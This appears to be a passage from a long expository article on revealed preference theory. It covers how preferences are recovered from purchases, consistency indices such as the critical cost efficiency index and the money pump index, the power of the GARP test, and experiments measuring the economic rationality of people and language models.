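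A single utility function doesn't show this uncertainty. The function built from solution A predicts that Cara will buy exactly (4, 1), while the one built from solution B predicts (1¾, 2½). The two predictions are equally precise, and there is no reason in the receipts to prefer either.

An observer who reports the ranges for compensation and purchases separately also overstates what is possible, because their extremes can't always occur together. If 3 were enough to compensate Cara, three loaves would be as good to her as (4, 1). In observation 3 she chose (1, 3) when three loaves were cheaper, so she would prefer (1, 3) to both. She would then never choose (4, 1) from the new budget.

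### When more data lead to a single preference

More purchases can only narrow these ranges, but may do so slowly. If Cara buys (4, 1) from the new budget, the observer learns that (4, 1) is at least as good as (1, 3). If she buys (2½, 2) instead, the observer learns that it is at least as good as both of those bundles, but still can't rank the two against each other.

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) describes Andreu Mas-Colell's 1978 proof that, as a list of purchases grows, any preferences that fit it converge to the one preference behind the demand function. The proof assumes that some preference generates the whole demand function and that the list grows rich enough to cover that function. It also requires that demand not change too abruptly with income and that it meet a condition when some prices approach zero.

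Offering Cara a direct choice between (4, 1) and (1, 3) would be quicker. Chambers and colleagues study experiments made up of such choices. The experimenter must use a set of options that comes arbitrarily close to every possible option, and must eventually offer every pair from that set. The person picks one option from each pair, even if the two are equally good.

Suppose an observer sees a growing list of choices and, at each stage, picks a preference that fits the list so far from a class that meets three conditions. These preferences converge to a single preference, whichever fitting one the observer picks at each stage. If the limit strictly ranks x above y, the fitted preferences eventually do too.

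1. *Every preference is continuous.* If x is strictly better than y, it stays better after small enough changes to either.
2. *Every preference is locally strict.* Whenever x is at least as good as y, some option near x is strictly better than some option near y. This generalises local non-satiation and rules out whole regions of indifference.
3. *The class is closed.* If a sequence of preferences in the class converges, its limit is in the class too.

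Without assuming continuity, the observer can learn nothing about options the experimenter never offers, however close they are to ones that are offered. The assumption is false for Gus, who wants more apples and considers bread only to break ties. An observer who assumes continuity and monotonicity converges on a preference for apples alone, which fits Gus's choices in the experiment as well as it fits his purchases, and never learns that he likes bread.

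An example from the paper shows why the third condition matters. Suppose that Otto always prefers more rice and chooses between pairs of amounts above zero and up to 1 kilo. The observer fits a utility function that equals 1 at zero rice, falls to 0 at some tiny amount, and then rises steadily to 1 at a full kilo. This function fits every choice so far if the tiny amount is smaller than any Otto has been offered. As the offers get smaller, the observer can move the dip closer to zero, but every fitted function still gives zero rice the same utility as a full kilo. The limit of the fitted preferences is not locally strict, even though each of them is.

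In general, the problem is worse, because for any preference and any experiment, some sequence of locally strict preferences fits all the person's choices and converges to complete indifference.

Monotonicity solves this problem for bundles of goods. Suppose the observer considers only continuous preferences that satisfy a weak form of transitivity and in which more of every good is strictly better. This class of preferences is closed, and every preference in it is locally strict. Rice then has to be better than no rice. A finite list of purchases at ordinary prices can't refute continuity or monotonicity, but an observer who expects more data to reveal the person's preference has to assume both, or other conditions with the same effect. Direct choices can at least test monotonicity, because Otto might choose the smaller amount.

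A weaker form of monotonicity, in which more is never worse but need not be better, is enough if the choices contain more information. *Recovering utility* (2023) requires the fitted preference to reproduce the choices exactly, including which options tie for best. Continuous preferences then converge for suitable experiments.

In all these results the ranking converges, but the utility functions need not, because the observer can renumber the utility levels at every stage without changing the ranking. *Preference Identification* (2018), an earlier version of the paper by Chambers and colleagues, proves only that utility functions approach the person's own if they are chosen carefully.

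People also make mistakes, so there may be no preference that fits all their choices. Chambers and colleagues then estimate the person's preference as the one that contradicts the fewest choices. If the experimenter draws the pairs at random and the person is more likely to pick the better option than the worse one, the estimate still converges to the true preference.

Estimating a person's preferences accurately from choices that include mistakes may take a very long time. For lotteries over three prizes, suppose the person has expected-utility preferences and the chance of a mistake stays below some fixed level under one half. The number of choices needed to guarantee a given accuracy then grows as the inverse sixteenth power of the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the number by 65,536. This is an upper limit, and a real experiment may need far fewer choices.

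### When the shopper also chooses how much to spend

All the comparisons so far take the amount spent as given. Supermarket shoppers usually decide how much to spend after seeing the prices, and they can spend whatever they save on something else. *Revealed Price Preference* uses this to compare prices instead of bundles.

The table gives the cost of each of Cara's bundles at each set of prices, with her actual spending in bold.

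| | (3, 3) | (4, 1) | (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices (3, 3) | **18** | 15 | 12 |
| Prices (1, 2) | 9 | **6** | 7 |
| Prices (2, 1) | 9 | 9 | **5** |

We find revealed preferences between bundles by comparing Cara's spending with the other numbers in the same row, and between prices by comparing it with the other numbers in the same column. At prices (3, 3), Cara paid 18 for the bundle (3, 3), which would have cost 9 at either of the other sets of prices. She could have bought the same food at those prices and had 9 left over, so both sets of prices are strictly revealed preferred to prices (3, 3).

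The two kinds of comparison are consistent, though they rank the observations differently. Cara's food was better in observation 1 than in observation 2, but she was better off at the prices in observation 2, where she spent 12 less on food and had that much more for everything else.

The matching condition on the data is the *generalised axiom of price preference* (GAPP), which forbids any cycle of revealed preferences between prices that contains a strict preference. It holds exactly when some utility function U(x, −e) explains the purchases, where x is the bundle and e is the amount spent. In this model the shopper can choose any bundle, but for a given bundle, utility falls as spending rises.

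The proof turns the problem back into Afriat's. The observer picks a number M larger than any amount spent and adds an imaginary good, "money left over", with a price of 1 and a quantity of M minus the spending. The extra cost of enlarged bundle j over enlarged bundle i, at the prices of observation i, is then

p_i·x_j + (M − p_j·x_j) − M = p_i·x_j − p_j·x_j.

This is the cost of bundle j at prices i minus its cost at prices j, the comparison down a column. The original purchases therefore satisfy GAPP exactly when the enlarged ones satisfy GARP, and Afriat's formula gives the utility function. Likewise, one set of prices is at least as good as another under every such utility function exactly when a chain of revealed price preferences leads from the first to the second. Cara's purchases don't rank prices (1, 2) and (2, 1).

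Neither axiom implies the other. Two pairs of purchases from the paper show this:

| Purchases | GARP | GAPP |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) at prices (2, 1), and (0, 1) at prices (1, 2) | Holds | Fails |
| (2, 1) at prices (2, 1), and (0, 2) at prices (1, 4) | Fails | Holds |

In the first row, each bundle would have cost half as much at the other prices, so each set of prices is revealed better than the other. A shopper who received a windfall before the larger purchase could behave this way. In the second row, the shopper's ranking of the two goods may depend on how much money is left. If the second good is wine, someone who has spent more on shopping may have less left for going out and so prefer to drink at home. GARP assumes that the ranking of bundles doesn't depend on other spending. The two axioms coincide when the shopper spends the same amount every time, so Ben, who spent 7 in both weeks,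 fails both.

GAPP also needs prices in comparable units. Changing one receipt from pounds to pence never affects GARP, but under GAPP those prices would count as a hundred times higher. Over longer periods, the observer has to correct for inflation and assume that the shopper's total budget keeps up with it. If the budget could change by any amount between purchases, every list would fit some utility function of this kind.

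*Revealed Price Preference* applies the method to British households with cars and children. The survey covered different households each year, so the analysis assumes that the mix of preferences in the population stayed the same over each six-year period. It estimates that, after correcting for inflation, 80.3% of households were better off at 1977 prices than at 1976 prices, and between 15.0% and 15.5% were worse off. For 1979 and 1980, between 51.7% and 53.0% were better off at the 1979 prices and 46.3% at the 1980 prices.

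These ranges are narrow, but they depend on the model being right for 1975 to 1980. When the analysis divided spending into three groups of goods, the data for those years fitted the model poorly (p = 0.04). With four and five groups, the p-values were 0.25 and 0.30, which give no reason to reject the model.

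## Measuring how far choices are from utility maximisation

The rankings and predictions above require choices that satisfy GARP, and many real lists of purchases don't. As Dziewulski and colleagues note, a list either satisfies the axiom or fails it. A shopper whose fifty receipts contain one contradiction worth a penny fails, just like a shopper who contradicts herself every week. Adding purchases can make a list fail but can never make a failing list pass. Economists therefore use indices to measure how badly a list fails.

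Dan, the shopper who wanted only one apple and one loaf, is a convenient test case. He bought (4, 1) at prices (2, 1) and (1, 4) at prices (1, 2). He spent 9 each time, although the other bundle would have cost 6.

### Shrinking budgets and dropping purchases

Afriat proposed the most widely used index in 1973. The observer picks a number e between 0 and 1 and counts x_i as revealed preferred to x_j only if

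p_i·x_j ≤ e p_i·x_i,

and strictly so if the left side is smaller. Lowering e removes revealed preferences, and with them cycles. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), or efficiency index for short, is the upper limit of the values of e at which the choices satisfy GARP. Dan's two choices contradict each other as long as 6 is less than 9e, so his index is 2/3.

Varian's version, from 1990, gives each observation its own factor e_i and keeps the factors as close to 1 as possible, for instance by maximising their average. Shrinking one of Dan's budgets to just under 2/3 of its size removes the contradiction, and the other can stay whole, so the average can come as close as we like to 5/6. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) describes the efficiency index, which uses the smallest factor as the score, as another way of combining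 such factors.

The Houtman–Maks index, from 1985, is the largest share of the observations that together satisfy GARP. One of Dan's two purchases must be dropped, so his index is 1/2. The index can be used even where shrinking a budget makes no sense. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses it for survey respondents who have an ideal answer and dislike departures from it in either direction.

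### The money pump index

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) measure how much a trader could earn from a shopper's contradictions. For a cycle of m revealed preferences, their index divides the trader's profit by what the shopper spent:

(the sum of p_i·(x_i − x_{i+1})) / (the sum of p_i·x_i),

where both sums run around the cycle and x_{m+1} is x_1. For Dan this is (3 + 3)/(9 + 9) = 1/3. The index counts only cycles that violate GARP. Cara, from whom a trader could have earned 2, satisfies GARP and so scores zero.

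A list may contain several such cycles, and Echenique, Lee and Shum recommend taking the mean or median of the cycles' indices. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example in which three purchases form three cycles, with indices of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.125 and a mean of about 0.19.

Two more recent indices measure other things:

- Dean and Martin's *minimum cost index* is the cost of the cheapest set of revealed preferences whose removal breaks every cycle, relative to total spending. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) explains that it responds to both the number and the severity of the violations. Dan has to lose one comparison worth 3 out of total spending of 18, which gives 1/6.
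- Apesteguia and Ballester's *swaps index* measures how much of each budget set was better than the chosen bundle. If Dan prefers (4, 1), then on the day he bought (1, 4) he passed up every affordable bundle with at least four apples and one loaf. These bundles make up a ninth of that budget set.

### When the indices disagree

Pia also leaves two receipts, a rescaled version of an example in Echenique (2021), *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*.

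| | Prices | Bought | Spent | Cost of her other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pia, week 1 | (1, 2) | (4, 8) | 20 | 10 |
| Pia, week 2 | (2, 1) | (10, 0) | 20 | 16 |

Her efficiency index is 16/20 = 0.8, and her money pump index is (10 + 4)/40 = 0.35. For comparison, suppose Dan had made his first purchase nine times, always at the same prices, and then his second purchase once.

| | Efficiency index | Largest consistent share | Money pump index of the worst cycle |
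|---|---|---|---|
| Dan, two purchases | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Pia | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Dan, ten purchases | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

Pia looks more consistent than Dan by the efficiency index but less consistent by the money pump index. Removing the weakest comparison in a cycle is enough to break it, so the efficiency index doesn't reflect the 10 that Pia could have saved in week 1, while the money pump index adds up both savings. The ten-purchase version of Dan does worse than Pia by the efficiency index but much better by the Houtman–Maks index, which depends on the number of exceptions and not their size.

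Dan's mean money pump index is oddly low, at about 0.075. His ten purchases contain 986,409 cycles that violate GARP, because any of the nine identical purchases can join a cycle in any order. Each extra one adds 9 to the cycle's spending and nothing to the profit, which lowers that cycle's index.

Echenique argues that economists should be wary of calling the shopper with the higher efficiency index more rational. He imagines two shoppers who switch between the same two sets of tastes. One follows the second set in one purchase out of ten, and the other in every second purchase. Both have an efficiency index of 0.8, although their largest consistent shares are 0.9 and 0.5. In another example, the index rises as a shopper's two sets of tastes move further apart. That result is less persuasive because it depends on measuring the distance between tastes by spending shares.

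### What an approximate rationalisation claims

Choices satisfy GARP at a given e exactly when some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function ranks every chosen bundle at least as high as all bundles that cost at most the share e of what the shopper spent. Polisson and Quah prove this with a modified form of the Afriat inequalities:

u_j ≤ u_i + λ_i (p_i·x_j − e p_i·x_i).

For Dan with e = 2/3, both differences in brackets are 6 − 6 = 0, so levels of 0 and weights of 1 solve the inequalities. The utility function is

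U(apples, loaves) = min{2 × apples + loaves, apples + 2 × loaves} − 6.

Both of Dan's purchases have a utility of 0, as does (2, 2), which would have cost 6 at either set of prices. According to this function, he therefore overspent by exactly a third each time.

An efficiency index of 0.9 therefore means two things. First, for any share slightly above 10%, there is a utility function under which the shopper never overspent by more than that share. Second, under every continuous, increasing utility function, on at least one purchase the shopper could have reached the same utility and saved 10%, or as close to 10% as we like.

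Many empirical papers instead say that such a shopper "wastes" 10% of their income. Echenique objects that the word implies the shopper could have reached some level of welfare for less money, and these papers never say what measure of welfare they mean. The percentage also doesn't measure what the shopper could have saved on the same bundles. If Pia had bought each of her bundles at the other week's prices, she would have spent 26 instead of 40, a saving of 35%, but her index of 0.8 suggests 20%.

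Echenique recommends Polisson and Quah's wording, and they see no difficulty in interpreting the index. Both sides agree on what the index means but disagree about how far to rely on it. In Polisson and Quah's reading, each purchase has its own utility target, and savings from moving purchases between occasions don't count, since a family may want more food during a festival even though food costs more then.

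Paweł Dziewulski has proposed a psychological reading, in which the index reflects a limited ability to tell similar bundles apart.

### A perfect score for choices that fail

The efficiency index can equal 1 even though GARP fails. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives an example in which a shopper spends 12 on (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and 12 on (2, 5) at prices (1, 2). The second bundle would have cost 9 on the first occasion, so the first bundle is strictly revealed preferred to it. The first bundle would have cost exactly 12 on the second occasion, so the second bundle is revealed preferred to it, but only weakly. These two preferences form a cycle that violates GARP. Any e below 1 removes the weak preference and breaks the cycle, so the index is 1.

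Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, discusses this flaw because he proposes the gap between the index and 1 as a penalty for training language models. He proves that the flaw has zero probability under three conditions:

- The experimenter draws the prices independently from continuous distributions, with income either fixed or drawn independently of the prices.
- Each choice depends only on its own prices and income.
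- The chooser spends the whole budget.

Round-number prices, which are common in experiments, don't meet the first condition.

The money pump index doesn't have this flaw. It is 3/24 = 1/8 in Lanier and Quah's example, and the largest consistent share is 1/2. But both indices are unstable. If the shopper had bought (3.99, 4.02) instead of (4, 4), the bundle would still cost 12 at the first prices but would cost 12.03 at the second. GARP would then hold, the money pump index would fall to 0 and the consistent share would jump to 1.

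Lanier and Quah prove that no index can avoid both problems. Bundles of this kind can come as close to (4, 4) as we like while GARP still holds. An index that is continuous in the bundles and gives every consistent list a perfect score must therefore also give one to the list with (4, 4). They consider the efficiency index's flaw mild because, whenever the index is 1, arbitrarily small changes to the bundles can restore GARP.

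The conflict disappears for some narrower classes of utility function. For example, the test for homogeneous utility requires products of cost ratios to be at least 1, so a limit of lists that pass the test also passes.

### Which indices are hard to compute

The efficiency index is easy to compute, usually by a binary search that tests GARP at some value of e and then tries a higher or lower one depending on the result. This gives an approximation, but Lanier and Quah note that the exact value is one of at most T² numbers for a list of T purchases. The test result can change only where e equals one of the cost ratios (p_i·x_j)/(p_i·x_i). Fifty purchases have 2,450 such ratios, and a binary search through them takes about a dozen tests.

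Varian's index, the Houtman–Maks index, and the mean and median money pump indices are NP-hard to compute. A method that computed any of them quickly for every list of purchases would also solve a large class of other hard problems quickly. With 25 purchases, there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten. The highest and lowest money pump indices are easier to compute. Smeulders and colleagues did so by adapting a fast algorithm for finding the cycle with the smallest average.

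Kader estimates the mean by sampling:

1. Put the n observations in a random order.
2. Take every cycle that follows this order for a stretch and then jumps straight back to its start, along with every two-way exchange between observations that aren't neighbours in the order. This gives (n − 1)² cycles.
3. Discard the cycles that don't violate GARP. Weight the others to correct for the fact that short cycles appear in more orderings than long ones.
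4. Repeat with new orderings and take the weighted average.

The computation took seconds on supermarket data for 396 households whose choices violate GARP. The results were close to those of Echenique, Lee and Shum, who had considered only cycles of up to four purchases.

Economists compute the Houtman–Maks index with integer programming, in which some of the unknowns are yes-or-no decisions. In the best earlier formulation, by Demuynck and Rehbeck, the number of these decisions grows with the square of the number of observations. A formulation by He and Hu needs only one per observation, for whether to keep it, so a thousand observations need a thousand decisions instead of about a million. Their program solves for potentials instead of levels and weights, and it applies an observation's inequalities only if it keeps that observation.

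He and Hu timed both formulations on simulated choices, with a limit of one hour per list:

| Simulated choices | Lists | Solved, earlier formulation | Solved, He and Hu | Mean time, earlier formulation | Mean time, He and Hu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly consistent | 119 | 79 | 119 | 1,405 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Random | 60 | 22 | 40 | 2,665 seconds | 1,256 seconds |

The first row shows a 42.5-fold gain, but the true difference is larger because the earlier formulation reached the limit on all 40 lists with 1,000 observations. Neither formulation solved any list of random choices with 500 or more observations of five goods. On one list of 500 observations, a rounding error also led the earlier formulation to keep 487 observations, which together violate GARP, instead of the correct 486.

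### Choosing a best-fitting utility function

An index can also help estimate a utility function for an inconsistent shopper. In 2018 Halevy, Persitz and Zrill proposed choosing, from a family of functions with a given formula, the one that makes the shopper's choices look least inefficient. Suppose the family is Cobb–Douglas, in which a shopper spends a fixed share of the budget on each good. The function that fits Dan best has equal shares, so his utility is apples times bread. Each of his purchases has a utility of 4, which he could have reached for about 5.66 instead of 9. He therefore wasted 37% of his spending, compared with 33% under the best function of any shape. The extra four percentage points come from the formula rather than from Dan's inconsistency, and Halevy and colleagues recommend this comparison for judging how well a formula fits.

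Lanier and Quah show that when no formula is assumed for the utility function, there is usually no best-fitting function. Under any continuous, increasing utility function that ranks Pia's (4, 8) above her (10, 0), she overspent in week 2. She could have bought (4, 8) for 16, or a slightly smaller bundle, still better than (10, 0), for slightly less. Her overspending under these functions is therefore always more than 20%, though some bring it as close to 20% as we like. Under any function that ranks (10, 0) at least as high as (4, 8), she overspent by half in week 1. No function brings her overspending down to exactly 20%, so none fits best.

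This happens whenever GARP fails with Varian's index or the swaps index. The efficiency index has rare exceptions, and Dan is one because both of his comparisons become ties at the same value of e.

This result leaves estimates within a family like Cobb–Douglas intact, since such a family can have a best-fitting member. It matters to an observer who wants conclusions about welfare that don't depend on a formula. For this, Lanier and Quah propose a *robust preference*. A bundle x is robustly preferred to y if there is some utility function such that every function that fits at least as well ranks x at least as high as y. Pia robustly prefers (4, 8) to (10, 0), because every function under which she overspends by less than half ranks the bundles that way.

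The answer still depends on which index is used. Under the Houtman–Maks index, dropping either of Pia's purchases is equally good, so the best-fitting functions differ on which bundle she prefers.

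## How demanding the test is, and how people and language models do on it

Ann's two purchases satisfied GARP, but almost any purchases would have. She could have afforded every week 1 option in week 2, so her choices could conflict only if she bought exactly four loaves and no apples in week 2. Any other way of spending her money, however careless, would also have given her an efficiency index of 1.

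A pass is therefore informative only if the test has *power*, the chance that it would reject choices made without regard to utility. Power depends on the budgets, and an observer can calculate it before seeing what anyone bought.

### Budgets that cross

Two purchases can contradict each other only if the shopper could have afforded each bundle when buying the other. This can't happen if one budget set lies entirely inside the other. For example, if a family's income rises by 10% and no price changes by more than 2%, the new budget line lies wholly outside the old one, so the family's purchases before and after the change can't conflict.

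Ben's two budget lines cross. He had 7 to spend each week, and bread cost twice as much as apples in week 1 and half as much in week 2. To contradict himself, he had to spend at least two thirds of his money on the more expensive good both times. Someone who picks a point at random on each line has a 1/3 chance of doing this each week, so the chance of a violation is 1/9. Ben's failure is striking because random choices would rarely fail on these budgets, but for the same reason a pass would have been only weak evidence that he chose consistently.

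Stephen Bronars proposed this benchmark in 1987. The observer simulates many shoppers who choose at random from the actual budgets, and the share who violate GARP measures the power of the test. That share is zero for Ann's budgets and about 10% for Cara's.

More purchases raise the test's power. A random chooser who faced each of Ben's two budgets ten times would fail about 97% of the time, because one bad choice on each budget line is enough to fail.

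Reinhard Selten's 1991 measure, the *Area* of a theory, is the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. Beatty and Crawford applied it to consumer choice in 2011 by calculating what share of all choices that use up the budgets satisfy GARP. If the simulated shoppers spread their choices evenly over each budget, the Area is 1 minus Bronars's power, or 8/9 for Ben.

Selten's score for a theory is the share of people who pass minus the Area. If 95% of people passed on Ben's two budgets, the score would be 0.06. If 60% passed on the twenty budgets, where the Area is about 0.03, the score would be 0.57. The lower pass rate would therefore be much better evidence for utility maximisation.

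### More goods make the test weaker

The test becomes easier to pass as the number of goods grows, even though choosing among more goods is harder. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) prove that, with a fixed number of observations, the share of possible behaviour that satisfies GARP tends to one exponentially fast as goods are added. In their illustration with two budgets, this share, the Area, is 40/49 (about 0.82) with two goods and about 0.95 with three.

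For example, suppose half of Ben's goods cost 1 in week 1 and 2 in week 2, and the other half the reverse. However many goods there are, a violation requires him to spend at least two thirds of his money on the more expensive half in both weeks. A random chooser, for whom every division of the money among the goods is equally likely, becomes less likely to do this as the number of goods grows.

| Number of goods | Chance of spending two thirds on the dearer half in a given week | Chance of violating GARP | Area |
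|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.067 | 0.933 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.021 | 0.979 |
| 20 | 0.065 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

With many goods, most ways of dividing the money spread it across many of them, so the two halves of the goods get similar amounts. A very uneven split between the halves is rare, just as a long run of coin tosses rarely comes out two thirds heads.

The general proof shows that every cycle contains a step like this. It uses prices scaled so that each budget is 1. For a step from observation i to observation j, each good's price in i is divided by its price in j, and these ratios are averaged over all the goods. Ben's ratios are ½ and 2, which average 1.25 in both directions. Crawford and Tian show that the averages around any cycle multiply to at least 1. If the ratios differ between goods on any step, the product is more than 1, so at least one average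 must exceed 1.

At that step, a shopper who spread the money evenly in observation j would have bought a bundle too expensive for the budget in observation i. A revealed preference therefore requires spending skewed towards the goods with low ratios. The probability of enough skew falls exponentially with the number of goods K, which gives

Area ≥ 1 − C e^(−cK),

where C is the number of possible cycles and c is a positive constant. C depends only on the number of observations, so with enough goods the exponential term makes the product as small as one likes.

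The theorem assumes that price ratios stay within fixed bounds and that relative prices keep varying as goods are added. It doesn't imply that every additional good weakens the test. For example, adding a third good with the same price in both weeks would leave a random chooser's risk of failing the test on Ben's budgets at 1/9.

A second proof uses the Afriat inequalities. With many goods, the cost of a random bundle at another observation's prices is close to its average, and the inequalities built from those averages have a solution with slack. With the prices scaled as above, even equal weights solve them. Random spending on enough goods therefore usually passes a stricter test than GARP.

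### How many goods are too many

Crawford and Tian simulated random spending at realistic prices to find out how soon the test loses power, which can't be worked out from the formula. They took the spread of prices from scanner records of nearly a million grocery purchases by 2,100 households in the Denver area between 1993 and 1995.

With ten observations, the Area exceeds 0.9 at 9 goods and 0.95 at 11. With twenty, it exceeds those levels at 13 and 15 goods. Even with fifty, it reaches 0.95 by 20 goods. A supermarket sells thousands of products, so a household that passes GARP on a few dozen weekly baskets has shown very little, unless the observer combines the products into a few groups.

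The test is more demanding when prices vary less, because similar budgets cross more often. With 25 observations, halving the spread parameter of the price distribution raises the number of goods at which the Area reaches 0.9 from 14 to 42.

Another remedy is to divide the goods into groups and assume more about the shopper's utility. It may be weakly separable, as in the example of food and petrol, or additively separable, which means that overall utility is the sum of the utilities from the groups. With 24 goods and ten observations, the Areas are:

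| Assumption | Three groups of eight | Six groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |
| Weak separability | at most 0.73 | at most 0.07 |
| Additive separability | 0.66 | 0.005 |

This makes the test much more demanding, but a household that fails it may still be maximising a utility function that doesn't divide into those groups.

Experimenters can also choose the budgets. In one common design, they randomly draw the maximum affordable amount of each good from a fixed range, and discard budgets where every maximum is in the lower half of that range. This removes small budgets, which often lie inside others. With 25 budgets and 20 goods, this design gives an Area of 0.60, compared with 0.99 at prices like those in the scanner data.

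Setting each new budget so that the shopper can exactly afford the previous choice does worse than drawing budgets without this adjustment. With ten goods, the Area is 0.97 with the adjustment and 0.77 without it. The adjustment should give the shopper a chance to contradict the previous choice, but an extreme relative price can push the next budget line so far in or out that it barely crosses the earlier ones.

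All these figures use evenly distributed random spending as the alternative to utility maximisation. Real households spend most of their money on a small share of products, so their spending is more skewed than the simulated households' spending. The test may therefore have more power against the mistakes real people make than the Area suggests, or it may have less, because someone who always divides their money in the same proportions satisfies GARP on any set of budgets.

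### People in the laboratory

Most experiments use two goods, which keeps the Area low. In 2001 Harbaugh, Krause and Berry tested children. In 2002 Andreoni and Miller had people divide money between themselves and someone else at varying exchange rates. In 2014 Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman tested a nationally representative Dutch sample on choices about risk, using 25 budgets from the design that discards small budgets.

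*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) collects the average efficiency indices from comparable human experiments. They range from 0.881 to 0.980 for choices about risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for choices about giving. Differences within these ranges may partly reflect how many budgets each experiment used, because adding budgets can lower a person's index but never raise it.

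*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a harder test, from an experiment that Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. Each of 154 subjects divided money among three securities 50 times. Each security paid out in a different one of three possible states. Subjects knew that state 2 had a probability of 1/3, but they knew only that the probabilities of states 1 and 3 added up to 2/3.

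Only 20 subjects (13%) satisfied GARP, but most of the others came close. The median efficiency index was 0.964, and three quarters of the subjects scored at least 0.924. The median was 0.968 in a similar experiment in which 168 people knew that each state had a probability of 1/3, so not knowing the probabilities does not seem to have made people less consistent.

With three goods, choices can violate GARP through longer cycles even when no two of them conflict. Here, though, every subject who violated GARP had at least one pair of conflicting choices, and checking only pairs gave the same efficiency index for all but four subjects. The earlier evidence that people violate GARP more often than its pairwise version is stronger support for checking longer cycles.

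GARP can't detect whether someone's choices make sense as bets. Quinn makes two choices in this experiment:

| | Prices for states 1, 2 and 3 | Bought | Spent | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | (1, 2, 3) | (2, 3, 1) | 11 | 13 |
| Choice 2 | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 3, 2) | 11 | 13 |

Neither bundle was affordable when Quinn chose the other, so GARP holds. But in choice 1 Quinn bought more of the state 2 security than of the state 1 security, although the state 2 security cost twice as much. That makes sense only if the probability of state 1 is below 1/3. Choice 2 likewise requires the probability of state 3 to be below 1/3. These two probabilities can't then add up to 2/3, so no single set of probabilities explains both choices. Quinn may dislike bets with unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

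Dembo and colleagues detect such patterns by computing further efficiency indices under stricter requirements. The first requires the utility function to treat states 1 and 3 alike and never to prefer a bet that is clearly worse given the known probabilities. The second requires it to treat all three states alike, and the third requires expected utility with equal probabilities. The shares of subjects scoring above 0.9 on these indices are 68.2%, 44.8% and 28.6%, respectively.

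Some of the gap between the first two figures is automatic, because a looser requirement is easier to meet. Dembo and colleagues therefore adapt Bronars's method by simulating random choosers whose scores match the real subjects' when all three states must be treated alike. They then relax the requirement for both groups. The real subjects' scores rise more, so their departures from equal treatment are not just noise. Many subjects seem to avoid unknown odds.

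### Language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, were the first to give a language model the same budget tasks. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo, now mainly of historical interest. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. In the four versions of the task, the goods were risky assets, payments now or in a month, payments to itself or another person, and meat and tomatoes. Each version ran 100 times. Andrews reports that the model's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four versions, higher than that of the 347 people in a parallel experiment.

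The score fell significantly when Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the budgets were the same. It also fell when the model had to pick from 11 options on the budget line.

Wang and colleagues repeated the risk and giving tasks with two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and two small ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They varied how the model received and answered the 25 questions, and ran each condition 100 times.

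| Average efficiency index | One question at a time | All 25 in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, giving | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, giving | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, giving | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
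| Qwen2.5-7B, giving | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

In the first column, all four models score significantly higher than simulated random choosers. Changing the format barely affects the large models' scores but can lower the small models' scores by up to 24 points. Part of the drop under multiple choice may come from the menu, because a coarse menu, like goods sold only in whole units, can make even a consistent chooser violate GARP.

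A perfect score doesn't show that the model used the prices. A model that puts 50 points on each good every time scores exactly 1, because fixed spending shares maximise a Cobb–Douglas utility function. The model could also see its earlier answers, either in the dialogue or in the text it had just written, so the scores don't show whether it would choose consistently across separate conversations.

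The evidence conflicts on whether assigning a model a role affects its index. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, told OpenAI's o1-mini to act as various experts and reports average indices of 0.127 for a biotechnology expert and 0.298 for an economist, compared with 0.916 for a plain agent. Wang and colleagues assigned their four models 14 personas, including occupations, and found no significant effect on the index in any of 112 comparisons.

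Wen's results are the less convincing of the two. The plain agent has more GARP violations than the biotechnology expert, 99 against 88, even though its index is far higher. Wen also gives GPT's average in the study by Chen and colleagues as 0.873, which doesn't match the figure of above 0.997. With two goods, an index as low as 0.127 is possible only if the relative price changes by a factor of more than 60 between tasks and the chooser favours whichever good has become more expensive.

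Personas may change what a model chooses even if they leave the efficiency index unchanged. In a separate set of games about sharing and risk, Wang and colleagues found that personas significantly changed the models' decisions in 35.7% of comparisons. An efficiency index can't detect such a change because it measures only whether the choices within a run are consistent with one another.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) look for instability that budget tests miss. They asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described by their expected return and risk, with each choice in its own prompt. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But moving a portfolio to another position in the list could change the value a model gave it, and adding a clearly worse third portfolio could change how strongly a model preferred one of the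 original two. These shifts matter most when two options are nearly equal in value.

A budget test that always lists the goods in the same order would not detect the effect of position, because a constant bias towards the first good looks the same as a taste for that good. The budget studies used models that are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

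### GARP as a training signal

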